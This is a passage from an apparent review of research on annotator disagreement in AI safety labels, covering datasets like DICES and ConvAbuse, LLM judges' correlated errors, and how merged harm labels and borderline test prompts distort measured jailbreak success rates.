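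The experts write the company's safety guidelines, so they know rules that an ordinary annotator doesn't, and their labels shouldn't be treated as the truth that the crowd missed. Wang and colleagues found that the crowd's and experts' answers correlated at 0.70 on political affiliation and 0.66 on harmful content, but only 0.39 on company policy. By topic, the correlation ranged from about 0.96 for violence and gore to 0.25 for personal insults, although some topics had few conversations and most of these estimates are imprecise. A company has good reason to prefer the experts' labels when checking compliance with its policy, but less reason when it wants to know what its users find harmful.

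### Which groups agree among themselves

The example of the demeaning jokes assumed a group whose members all agree. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested how far DICES contains such groups. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

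They calculated a similar figure for agreement between a group and everyone outside it, then divided the agreement within the group by this figure. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles many times and checked how often the shuffled groups gave equally extreme values.

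Neither age nor gender mattered much alone, but some combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | Members | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

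These groups are small, and Prabhakaran and colleagues ran many tests. After correction for the number of tests, only two figures in the table remain significant: the White men's ratio of safe to unsafe ratings and the Latine women's agreement with others. White men chose safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, while the whole pool chose it less than twice as often.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. That pattern did not appear in this study, where Latine women agreed with the other annotators more than White men did. But the researchers had deliberately recruited a mixed pool, so only nine of the 104 annotators were White men. The result could easily differ if most annotators came from one group.

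Even the group whose members agreed most had an alpha of only 0.24, so no group voted as a bloc. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so one Asian woman on a panel would represent the rest poorly. But these figures are averages over all 350 conversations, and a group could still be nearly unanimous about the few that concern it directly.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. Region made a clearer difference there, with ratios of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, both significant after correction. Such differences would not show up in a pool of annotators recruited in one country, however diverse.

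### How agreement varies with the question

*ConvAbuse* has far fewer annotators per message than DICES, but they also rated how severe the abuse was, whereas DICES has a simple overall label. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected its 6,837 examples from people's conversations with three systems: a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa, a bot that sold carbon offsets, and a version of ELIZA, an early program that imitates a psychotherapist.

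At least three annotators read each user message with the preceding exchange for context and rated it from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). For abusive messages, they also recorded the target, whether the abuse was explicit or implicit, and one or more of eight types of abuse.

| Question | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Is it racist? | 0.96 |
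| Is it sexual harassment? | 0.84 |
| Is it abusive at all? | 0.69 |
| Is it sexist? | 0.63 |
| Who or what is the target? | 0.61 |
| How severe is it? | 0.46 |
| Is it explicit or implicit? | 0.26 |

With only the binary label, the dataset's creators could have reported a respectable agreement score of 0.69 without discovering that annotators agreed almost perfectly about racism and much less about severity. The binary label also groups mild rudeness with incitement to violence. This affects some kinds of abuse more than others, since annotators rated 53% of insults to intelligence as mild but only 7% of racist abuse.

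The separate questions also help show where annotators disagreed. Some thought that all sexual harassment was sexist, while others reserved "sexist" for things like gendered slurs, so they could agree that a message was sexual harassment but disagree about whether it was sexist. On explicitness, annotators were more consistent with their own earlier answers than with one another, so carelessness can't fully explain their disagreement.

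Twenty-seven percent of the messages were labelled abusive by at least one annotator, but only 20% of the individual labels were "abusive". The two figures would be about the same if everyone agreed. The annotators were eight students of gender studies, seven of them white and most of them British, who had discussed difficult examples over three rounds of revising the guidelines. Even people with fairly similar backgrounds can therefore disagree about abuse. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about racism, but this doesn't show whether people who experience racism would agree with them.

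Cercas Curry and colleagues didn't force agreement, and they released every annotator's ratings for two of the three systems. Privacy rules prevented them from releasing the ratings for the third.

### Models that predict each annotator's vote

A developer who has the individual votes can train a model to predict them. Davani and colleagues did this with the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not, with at least three people per post.

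Their best model uses the language model BERT to turn a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. The model trains only on votes that people actually cast, but every vote helps train BERT, which all the annotators share. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 votes, and the researchers take the majority if they need a single answer.

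They compared this with a model trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models. The scores, in percent, are for predicting the majority label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| One output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| A separate model per annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |

A model with one output per annotator, which merged the votes only at the end, had a slightly higher F1 than a model trained on merged votes. It added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run, while training a separate model for each annotator took more than two and a half hours. But it also missed more hateful posts, so a moderator who cares most about recall might prefer the model trained on merged votes, at least at these settings. On six emotion-labelling tasks, the two approaches scored about the same.

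The better argument for this design is that it estimates how divided people would be. On the Gab posts, the variance of the 18 predicted votes averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. A moderation system could use this variance to send contested posts to a person. The predicted variance also tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty did.

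*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, places this design between an older and a newer approach. The older methods, which go back to 1979, assume that each item has a hidden true label and estimate how reliably each annotator finds it, so they treat all disagreement as annotator error. Newer models represent each annotator as a set of numbers learned from that person's votes, and combine those numbers with the text to predict the person's next vote. They don't need a separate output for each annotator, so they can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. Other models predict the soft label directly, without representing individual annotators.

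### Scoring predictions against a split vote

Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of these models because it requires one correct answer. Researchers can instead score the predictions for each annotator separately, or compare a predicted soft label with the real one. A common choice for soft labels is cross-entropy, where p is the real share of unsafe votes and q is the predicted share:

cross-entropy = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

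Lower scores are better. Here is how three predictions would score on the burglary conversation, where p is 0.6:

| Predicted share unsafe | Against the majority label | Difference from 0.6 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | correct | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | correct | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Scoring against the majority label counts the prediction of 0.95 as correct, although it badly underestimates the disagreement among annotators, and counts the prediction of 0.45 as an error, even though it is much closer to the real vote.

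Cross-entropy has problems too. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this conversation but 0 on a unanimous one, so equally good predictions score worse on a dataset with more disagreement. Xu and Jurgens also cite evidence that cross-entropy can penalise errors unevenly. If the real share is 0.6 and a model predicts 0.9, the score is 0.98, but swapping the two numbers gives 0.55. The simple difference is easier to interpret because it is 0.3 in both cases.

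Reporting only the average of individual annotators' scores can hide a failure. A model that predicts four people's votes with 90% accuracy and a fifth person's with 50% averages 82%, which looks fairly good even though the model predicts the fifth person's votes poorly.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 46 English datasets, including ConvAbuse and the Gab Hate Corpus. They hid 5% of the labels in each dataset and used 15 algorithms to predict them. They also calculated how often each annotator disagreed with others who rated the same text.

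The algorithms were designed to preserve unusual views, but they were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with the rest. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. If the labels and predictions were all yes or no, that would be 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. The effect is modest, but it didn't depend on any one family of algorithms.

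The number of labels an annotator had provided made no significant difference to this problem. The study is correlational, though, so it can't rule out that deliberately collecting more labels from the dissenters would help. Some dissenters may also have carelessly clicked at random, which no algorithm can predict.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should work on guidelines that increase agreement. Aroyo and Welty had earlier warned against a very similar approach, because guidelines can raise agreement by stopping people from recording what they think. A model trained on the resulting labels might score better only because the data no longer included the views that were hard to predict.

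## What annotators' disagreement shows about the label

Whether dataset creators should try to make annotators agree depends on why the annotators disagree. A disagreement over values may be worth recording, but a careless click is not, and a badly worded question needs rewriting. Dataset creators can't identify the cause from the vote count alone.

### Four causes of a split vote

When one annotator marks a text safe and another marks it unsafe, the disagreement can have several causes. They may have different values. For example, both may see that the text makes fun of a religion, but only one may think this harms anybody. The text may be ambiguous because it leaves out necessary context, such as whether two people trading insults are friends. One annotator may have made a mistake, such as missing the last line. Or they may be answering different questions. If one judged manners and the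 other judged intent, they would disagree about a polite request for burglary instructions.

A team can look for the cause of disagreement by asking the same annotators again a few weeks later, asking for their reasons, or changing the item or the question.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Reasons given | What brings agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Same answer | Both cite the same facts but judge them differently | Often nothing |
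| Ambiguous item | May change | Each fills the gap with a different assumption | More context |
| Mistake | Usually changes | One withdraws the answer | A second look |
| Different questions | Same answer | Each cites a different feature | A separate question about each feature |

These signs aren't perfectly reliable. Someone who has misunderstood a rule will probably make the same mistake twice, and people sometimes think of a reason for a label only after choosing it. Repeat labelling also doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they hold different values or because they read the question differently, since people give stable answers in both cases.

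A small change in wording can change the question annotators are answering. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it had the forbidden features. An annotator who takes "unsafe" to mean "contains an insult" may therefore label more interactions unsafe than one who takes it to mean "the user should get into trouble".

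### A hundred messages and no mistakes

Annotators who make no mistakes can still disagree severely if they interpret the specification differently. For example, if it asks them to mark "toxic" messages, Farah might mark offensive content while Gus marks jailbreak attempts.

| Messages | Number | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only offensive | 20 | toxic | not toxic |
| Only a jailbreak attempt | 20 | not toxic | toxic |
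| Both | 10 | toxic | toxic |
| Neither | 50 | not toxic | not toxic |

The two annotators agree on 60 of the 100 messages. Each marks 30 messages toxic, so by chance they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of the messages. Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05, which is hardly better than chance.

Two annotators can agree on only 60% of messages even though each labels a different construct without error. A manager who believed that every message had one correct label would attribute the disagreement to mistakes. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 60% agreement implies an error rate of about 28%. The manager might well dismiss both annotators on that basis.

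Adding a third annotator, Hana, breaks the ties, but the meaning of the majority label then depends on her.

| What Hana takes "toxic" to mean | Messages with a toxic majority | What the majority label means |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 30 | Offensive content |
| A jailbreak attempt | 30 | A jailbreak attempt |
| Either | 50 | Either |
| Both at once | 10 | Both at once |

The reported toxicity rate could be 10%, 30% or 50% for the same messages. If different people label different parts of the dataset, the label's meaning can also change between rows.

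A soft label doesn't fix this. With Farah and Gus alone, 40 messages get a soft label of 0.5, though half are plain insults and half are inoffensive jailbreak attempts. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't help. If 70% of a large pool read the question as Farah does, insults would score 0.7 and inoffensive jailbreak attempts 0.3, but these scores would measure how popular each reading of "toxic" is, not how harmful the messages are.

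Keeping each annotator's votes preserves more information than aggregating them, because Farah's votes correctly record which messages contain offensive content. But a researcher can use her votes that way only after finding out how she read the question. If the team had asked about offensive content and jailbreak attempts separately, Farah and Gus would have agreed on all 100 messages for both questions.

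### Asking annotators why

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tested explanations on a different task, deciding how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another. Annotators explained their labels, then judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own answers, and to 0.69 after they checked one another's.

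The first rise is good evidence that some of the disagreement was error, because annotators rejected their own answers. The second is weaker evidence, because colleagues may reject an unusual view that the annotator still defends.

A simpler approach is to ask annotators which rule they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. In the burglary case, Ana would have cited a rule about insults and Ben a rule about crime. This works only if the specification contains rules to cite.

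Free-text comments can reveal interpretations that a dataset's creators didn't expect. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Annotators were given fixed categories of harm, such as bias, violence and sexual content, and could add comments. They left 5,372 comments.

Annotators were told to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Others found a distorted face disturbing or took it as a sign of pain, although the researchers regarded distortion as a matter of image quality. An item with red paint that looked like blood seems to have been ambiguous, since some people said they would have been frightened without the explanation.

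The study also found that annotators rated the images as more harmful to other people than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap was 0.34 points among White annotators and 0.14 among Black annotators. Annotators answering only "Is this harmful?" would each have to choose whose harm to consider.

Comments aren't a representative sample of what annotators think, since a third of the annotators left none and 14% left more than 20 each. The comments are better for finding interpretations than for estimating how common each one is.

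Splitting a question can also change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) had people label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One version showed both options on one screen, while others split the task over two. A later analysis, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about three percentage points across five versions. That is fairly small compared with the change from 10% to 50% in the invented example, and some of it may be because different people saw each version.

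### Items with two defensible answers

Some items have more than one reasonable answer, however carefully people read them. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) give the example "William is such a Cheesehead!" An American may recognise a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur. Guerdan and colleagues call this ambiguity and distinguish it from vagueness, where the instructions don't define a cutoff. For example, "derogatory" is vague if nobody has specified how rude a remark has to be to count.

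They propose listing every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, and accepting any of these from a model. Otherwise the evaluation will mark down a model for a good answer that differs from the official one.

Accepting either answer is a fair way to score the model, but it can hide a fault in the specification. In the 100-message example, both answers would be acceptable for the 40 messages with only one of the two problems. A guard model that flagged only the 10 messages with both problems would score 100%, and so would one that flagged all 50 with either problem. A developer who wanted to stop insults or jailbreak attempts would still have to decide which messages to block.

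In a follow-up, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, suggest asking annotators to select every answer that could reasonably apply. They show that soft labels from ordinary yes-or-no questions lose this information:

share voting yes = share who accept only yes + (share who accept both × their chance of choosing yes)

A soft label of 0.5 could mean that half the annotators are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no". It could also mean that they all find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, nobody can recover the original opinions from the votes unless the task is fully specified. One way to specify it is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

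The difference can affect which AI judge a team chooses. When the researchers compared eight models on a toxicity task using forced answers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small came seventh. When they took all the acceptable answers into account, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse at matching human decisions about what was toxic.

Letting annotators select several answers helps only if they notice that more than one could apply. Farah and Gus would each confidently select one answer for an insult, Farah "toxic" and Gus "not toxic", because neither has thought of the other's reading.

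### Opinions and rulings

Dataset creators often haven't decided whether they want annotators to give their own opinions or apply one rule consistently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive annotation encourages people to use their own judgment, which is what a researcher needs when studying what people find hateful. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply the view in the guidelines, whether or not they share it, and a company needs this kind of label to enforce its content policy.

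Whether a dataset is descriptive or prescriptive determines what a disagreement means. In a descriptive dataset, it may reflect differences in people's beliefs, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. In a prescriptive dataset, it means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. If the creators never choose between the two, the labels neither represent people's opinions properly nor follow one rule.

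Röttger and colleagues illustrated this by having 60 people label 200 tweets as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

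The middle row is the most worrying for existing harm labels. People given a short definition agreed no more than people who relied only on their feelings, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. A team that writes a one-sentence specification will probably collect annotators' personal opinions, even if it wants them to apply the specification.

Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Prescriptive annotation needs fewer people, but someone has to choose the rule, and may choose badly if the people most affected have no say. The advantage of prescriptive annotation is that anyone can read the rule and object to it.

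### What 300 lines of rules can do

Berlin and Swanda, whose distinction between intent and content appeared earlier, have taken the prescriptive approach much further. For each category of harm, they write a "constitution" with required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long. They argue that nobody can keep this much in mind while labelling, so language models apply the rules and people decide what the rules should be. When models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and suggests a change for a person to review.

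Berlin and Swanda had human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) label 392 conversations from HarmBench using the same constitutions. They counted how often three people, or the three models, did not all agree about intent. The counts in the last column are calculated from their rates.

| Category | People, splits per 1,000 | Models, splits per 1,000 | Approximate number of splits, people and models |
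|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 and 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 and 33 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 and 5 |

The models were more consistent in every category, but the gap is large only for non-violent crime. Much of that gap may come from a single rule. The constitution counts piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda found 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was one of the three in the comparison, piracy could account for most of the 118 splits.

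In a descriptive dataset, these votes would show that most of these annotators don't regard piracy as a real crime. In a prescriptive dataset, three annotators didn't follow the labeling rule, and a majority vote would have marked about 100 conversations wrongly.

Some annotators also answered a different question from the one in the constitution. One request was for a note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two of the four annotators did not mark it as harassment, probably because they thought of it as hate speech. They were supposed to decide whether the request was harassment, but they seem to have decided which category suited it best.

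For a more realistic test, Berlin and Swanda used ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and compared the constitutions with paragraph-length definitions. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. Disagreement about hate speech started lower and generally fell less. Between Opus and Gemini, disagreement about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a difference within the margin of error.

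The reductions in disagreement may overstate the improvement, because stricter rules can reduce disagreement simply by making positive labels rarer. Under the harassment constitution, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. Suppose two models each flag 300 conversations in 10,000 and disagree about 240. Their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.59. If each flags 20 under a stricter rule and they disagree about 10, disagreement falls 24-fold but kappa rises only to about 0.75. Chance-corrected figures would show how much of the improvement comes from clearer rules.

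Some disagreement remained even with the long documents. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision. In one case, a user wanted to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning", and to make it as hard to detect as possible. Of the six models, only Opus accepted the educational purpose. The verdict depends on how suspicious one should be of the user, so the disagreement is closer to a difference in values than to a gap in the rules.

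### Agreement on the wrong answer

Detailed rules can produce consistent labels that don't measure the intended construct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They achieved high agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Counting every painful accident might validly measure how often people get hurt on screen, but few viewers would accept it as a measure of how violent a programme is.

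Kraus and Kroll conclude that teams should rely more on people's ordinary understanding of subjective concepts and not try to define them exhaustively. This is nearly the opposite of Berlin and Swanda's advice. Kraus and Kroll's approach suits a team that wants to know what users will think, but a company that blocks a user's message would have no rule to show them.

Berlin and Swanda's own records contain a good test of validity. Their first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Measured against human labels on HarmBench, it missed 26 of about 40 harassment cases, including 23 that all four annotators had marked as harassment. Most of the missed cases were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Models that followed this version faithfully would have agreed with one another while missing all 26. A later version raised F1 from 0.47 to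 0.65 but still missed 48% of the cases.

Models can also share errors that have nothing to do with the rules. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two replies. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

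The correlation among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a safety dataset was 0.60. Three judges with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge (71%).

Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies to avoid shared biases, although they acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share some. This may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that, on a general benchmark, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models. Combining strong judges with weaker open-weight ones raised majority accuracy on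 the safety dataset from 67% to 71%.

These studies count an answer as an error when it differs from the reference answer. On safety questions, models may share some errors because they consistently apply a different standard from the people who wrote the reference labels, just as Farah and Gus applied different standards.

A model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence still. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same but varied the set-up, for example by asking the two questions together or separately, or showing one tweet or six at a time. The median kappa was 0.91 between a model's repeated runs in the same set-up, 0.76 between its runs in different set-ups, and 0.54 between a model and the human majority. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model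 and set-up. Berlin and Swanda's detailed rules might reduce this variation, but their results don't show whether the rules do so, because each combination of model and definition was run only once per conversation.

### Objections to keeping every judgment

Perspectivism keeps every annotator's judgment instead of forcing agreement. Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach but doubt several of its assumptions, including that demographic groups explain most disagreement. In work they review, gender and education were poor predictors of people's labels for hate speech, while people's views on whether toxic content online is a problem helped a great deal in predicting them. Language can also affect labels. Some apparent errors by Venezuelan image labellers arose because Spanish words covered slightly different sets of objects from their English translations.

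A dataset that keeps all disagreement also keeps spam and careless answers. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority would remove genuine disagreement too, so Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent, or including a few items on which nobody could reasonably disagree.

Their more fundamental objection is that perspectivist researchers often don't say which disagreements are acceptable. A picture of a painted bird can reasonably be labeled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". Harm labels need limits too, and setting them means deciding whose views count and how much. Giving every vote equal weight is one such decision. Adapting a model to each user doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody still has to decide when the model should go along with a user's false beliefs.

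Majority voting and perspectivism both assume that each answer expresses a real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should establish this before deciding how to combine the answers. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A soft label would record both kinds of answer as diversity of views.

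Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that used a scale from 0 to 100. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In 16.7% of comparisons between prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

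Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This effect is large, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a model.

Part of the pattern may come from the study's threshold for inconsistency, which is a 15-point difference from an earlier answer. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely differ by that much. In a dataset with many harmful prompts, strict annotators will therefore tend to look consistent, and filtering may remove lenient people along with careless ones.

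Repeat ratings also can't detect annotators who consistently answer a different question from the one asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the test. Farah and Gus would get perfect scores too, so a researcher would have to ask them what they thought "toxic" meant.

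## How mixed labels distort safety scores

Most readers of a safety evaluation see only a rate, such as the share of replies that a judge marked harmful, and use it to decide which of two chatbots is safer or whether an update helped. These comparisons can still be valid when the judge makes mistakes, provided the mistakes affect both sides equally. That is less likely when one label covers several harms, even if the judge applies the same standard to every system.

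### From a judge's errors to a measured rate

A judge's catch rate is the share of harmful replies that it marks harmful (the same thing as recall, or the true-positive rate). Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless replies that it marks harmful. Together with the true rate of harm, they determine the rate that the judge will report on average:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

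The measured rate of harm counts both the harmful replies that the judge catches and the harmless replies that it flags by mistake. When harm is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the harmful replies caught. In an earlier example, random mislabelling raised a true rate of 5% to a measured 14% in this way.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally harmful systems look different. Both systems give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. But system A measures at 46% and system B at 60%. Their figures imply these counts:

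| Per 100 replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the judge catches them | 38 | 45 |
| Harmful, but the judge misses them | 12 | 5 |
| Harmless, but the judge flags them | 8 | 15 |
| All mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A judge's misses lower the measured rate of harmful replies and its false alarms raise it, so the error in that rate depends on the balance between the two. Accuracy reflects only their total. If a judge mislabels 20 of every 100 replies, a system with a true rate of 50% could have a measured rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. A judge that is equally accurate on every system can therefore still distort comparisons between them.

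Chouldechova and colleagues cite signs that this happens in practice. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In another comparison, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite order, so at least one ranking was wrong.

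### Two systems that do different kinds of harm

In the example above, the judge's error rates differ between the systems for some unstated reason. A merged label supplies a reason of its own. A judge usually finds some harms easier to recognise than others, so each harm has its own catch rate. If no reply contains more than one harm, the formula becomes:

measured rate = Σ (catch rate for each harm × true rate of that harm) + false-alarm rate × share of harmless replies

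Suppose a judge catches 90% of offensive replies and 40% of replies that give dangerous help, and never flags a harmless reply. System A's harmful replies are mostly offensive, while most of system B's give dangerous help.

| Per 100 replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 8 | 2 |
| Replies that give dangerous help | 2 | 8 |
| True rate of harm | 10% | 10% |
| Offensive replies caught, on average | 7.2 | 1.8 |
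| Dangerous replies caught, on average | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Measured rate of harm | 8% | 5% |

The judge treats both systems identically, but it catches 80% of A's harmful replies and only 50% of B's, because most of B's are the kind it tends to miss. System B therefore looks safer even though it gives dangerous help four times as often, in 8 replies per 100. If that rose to 15 per 100, B would still look slightly safer, with a measured rate of harmful replies of 7.8% and a true rate of 17%.

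Nobody can calculate the true rate of harm from the merged rate, even if they know both catch rates exactly. A measured rate of 8% could come from a system where 8.9% of replies are offensive and none are dangerous, or from one where 20% are dangerous and none are offensive. For a measured rate of 5%, the true rate could be anything from 5.6% to 12.5%. These ranges overlap, so a reader can't tell from the two scores which system produces harmful replies more often.

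Gaps of this size between harms are realistic. Detectors on ToxicChat had very different catch rates for jailbreak attempts and other toxic messages, and newer guard models show similar gaps. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new guard model with eight rival configurations, all limited to flagging 5% of harmless items. One rival, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 81% of hateful or harassing replies. None of the eight caught more than 51% of harmful replies about self-harm, so that version's two catch rates differ by at least 30 points. Iris Content Guard itself caught 95% and 93%, but its developers ran the test, and the two categories had only 59 and 74 replies. A judge with catch rates that close would hardly distort the comparison between A and B.

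Overall accuracy can hide a very low catch rate. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test in Arabic, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% of all unsafe replies but only 2 of the 42 hateful ones (4.8%). Its accuracy on the hate category was 62.5%, lower than the 65% it would have scored by answering "safe" every time.

### Test prompts that do not break the policy

The choice of test prompts can also make a measured rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large jailbreak evaluation, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Chatbots had answered between 31% and 52% of these prompts without any jailbreak, and more than 80% in some categories. Rates this high suggest either that the chatbots were remarkably unsafe or that many of the prompts were fairly innocent.

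Some prompts were clearly innocent, such as a request in the adult content category for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten "political activities" prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

The problem was partly that many prompts asked whether a chatbot *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, and a chatbot can say yes and ask for details without writing any. The policy's example of forbidden content was campaign material for particular demographic groups, so it was also unclear whether a generic script for calling voters broke the rule. The one clear case was a prompt asking how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused.

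A chatbot that refused that prompt and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%, although between zero and seven of its answers would break the policy. The rate would still be 90% with a judge that recognised compliance perfectly, because the mistake is counting compliance with these prompts as harm. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, their highest for any category, and took this as evidence that the models were vulnerable despite OpenAI's ban.

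Merging the categories into a single rate makes such a problem harder to notice. Only ten of the 160 prompts are political, so the overall rate doesn't show that this category consists mostly of borderline requests.

### Whether two rates estimate the same quantity

Two rates may not be comparable even if the judge and prompts are perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Both figures may be accurate, but the difference doesn't show which treatment is better. The researchers therefore require compared rates to estimate the same kind of quantity, a condition they call conceptual coherence.

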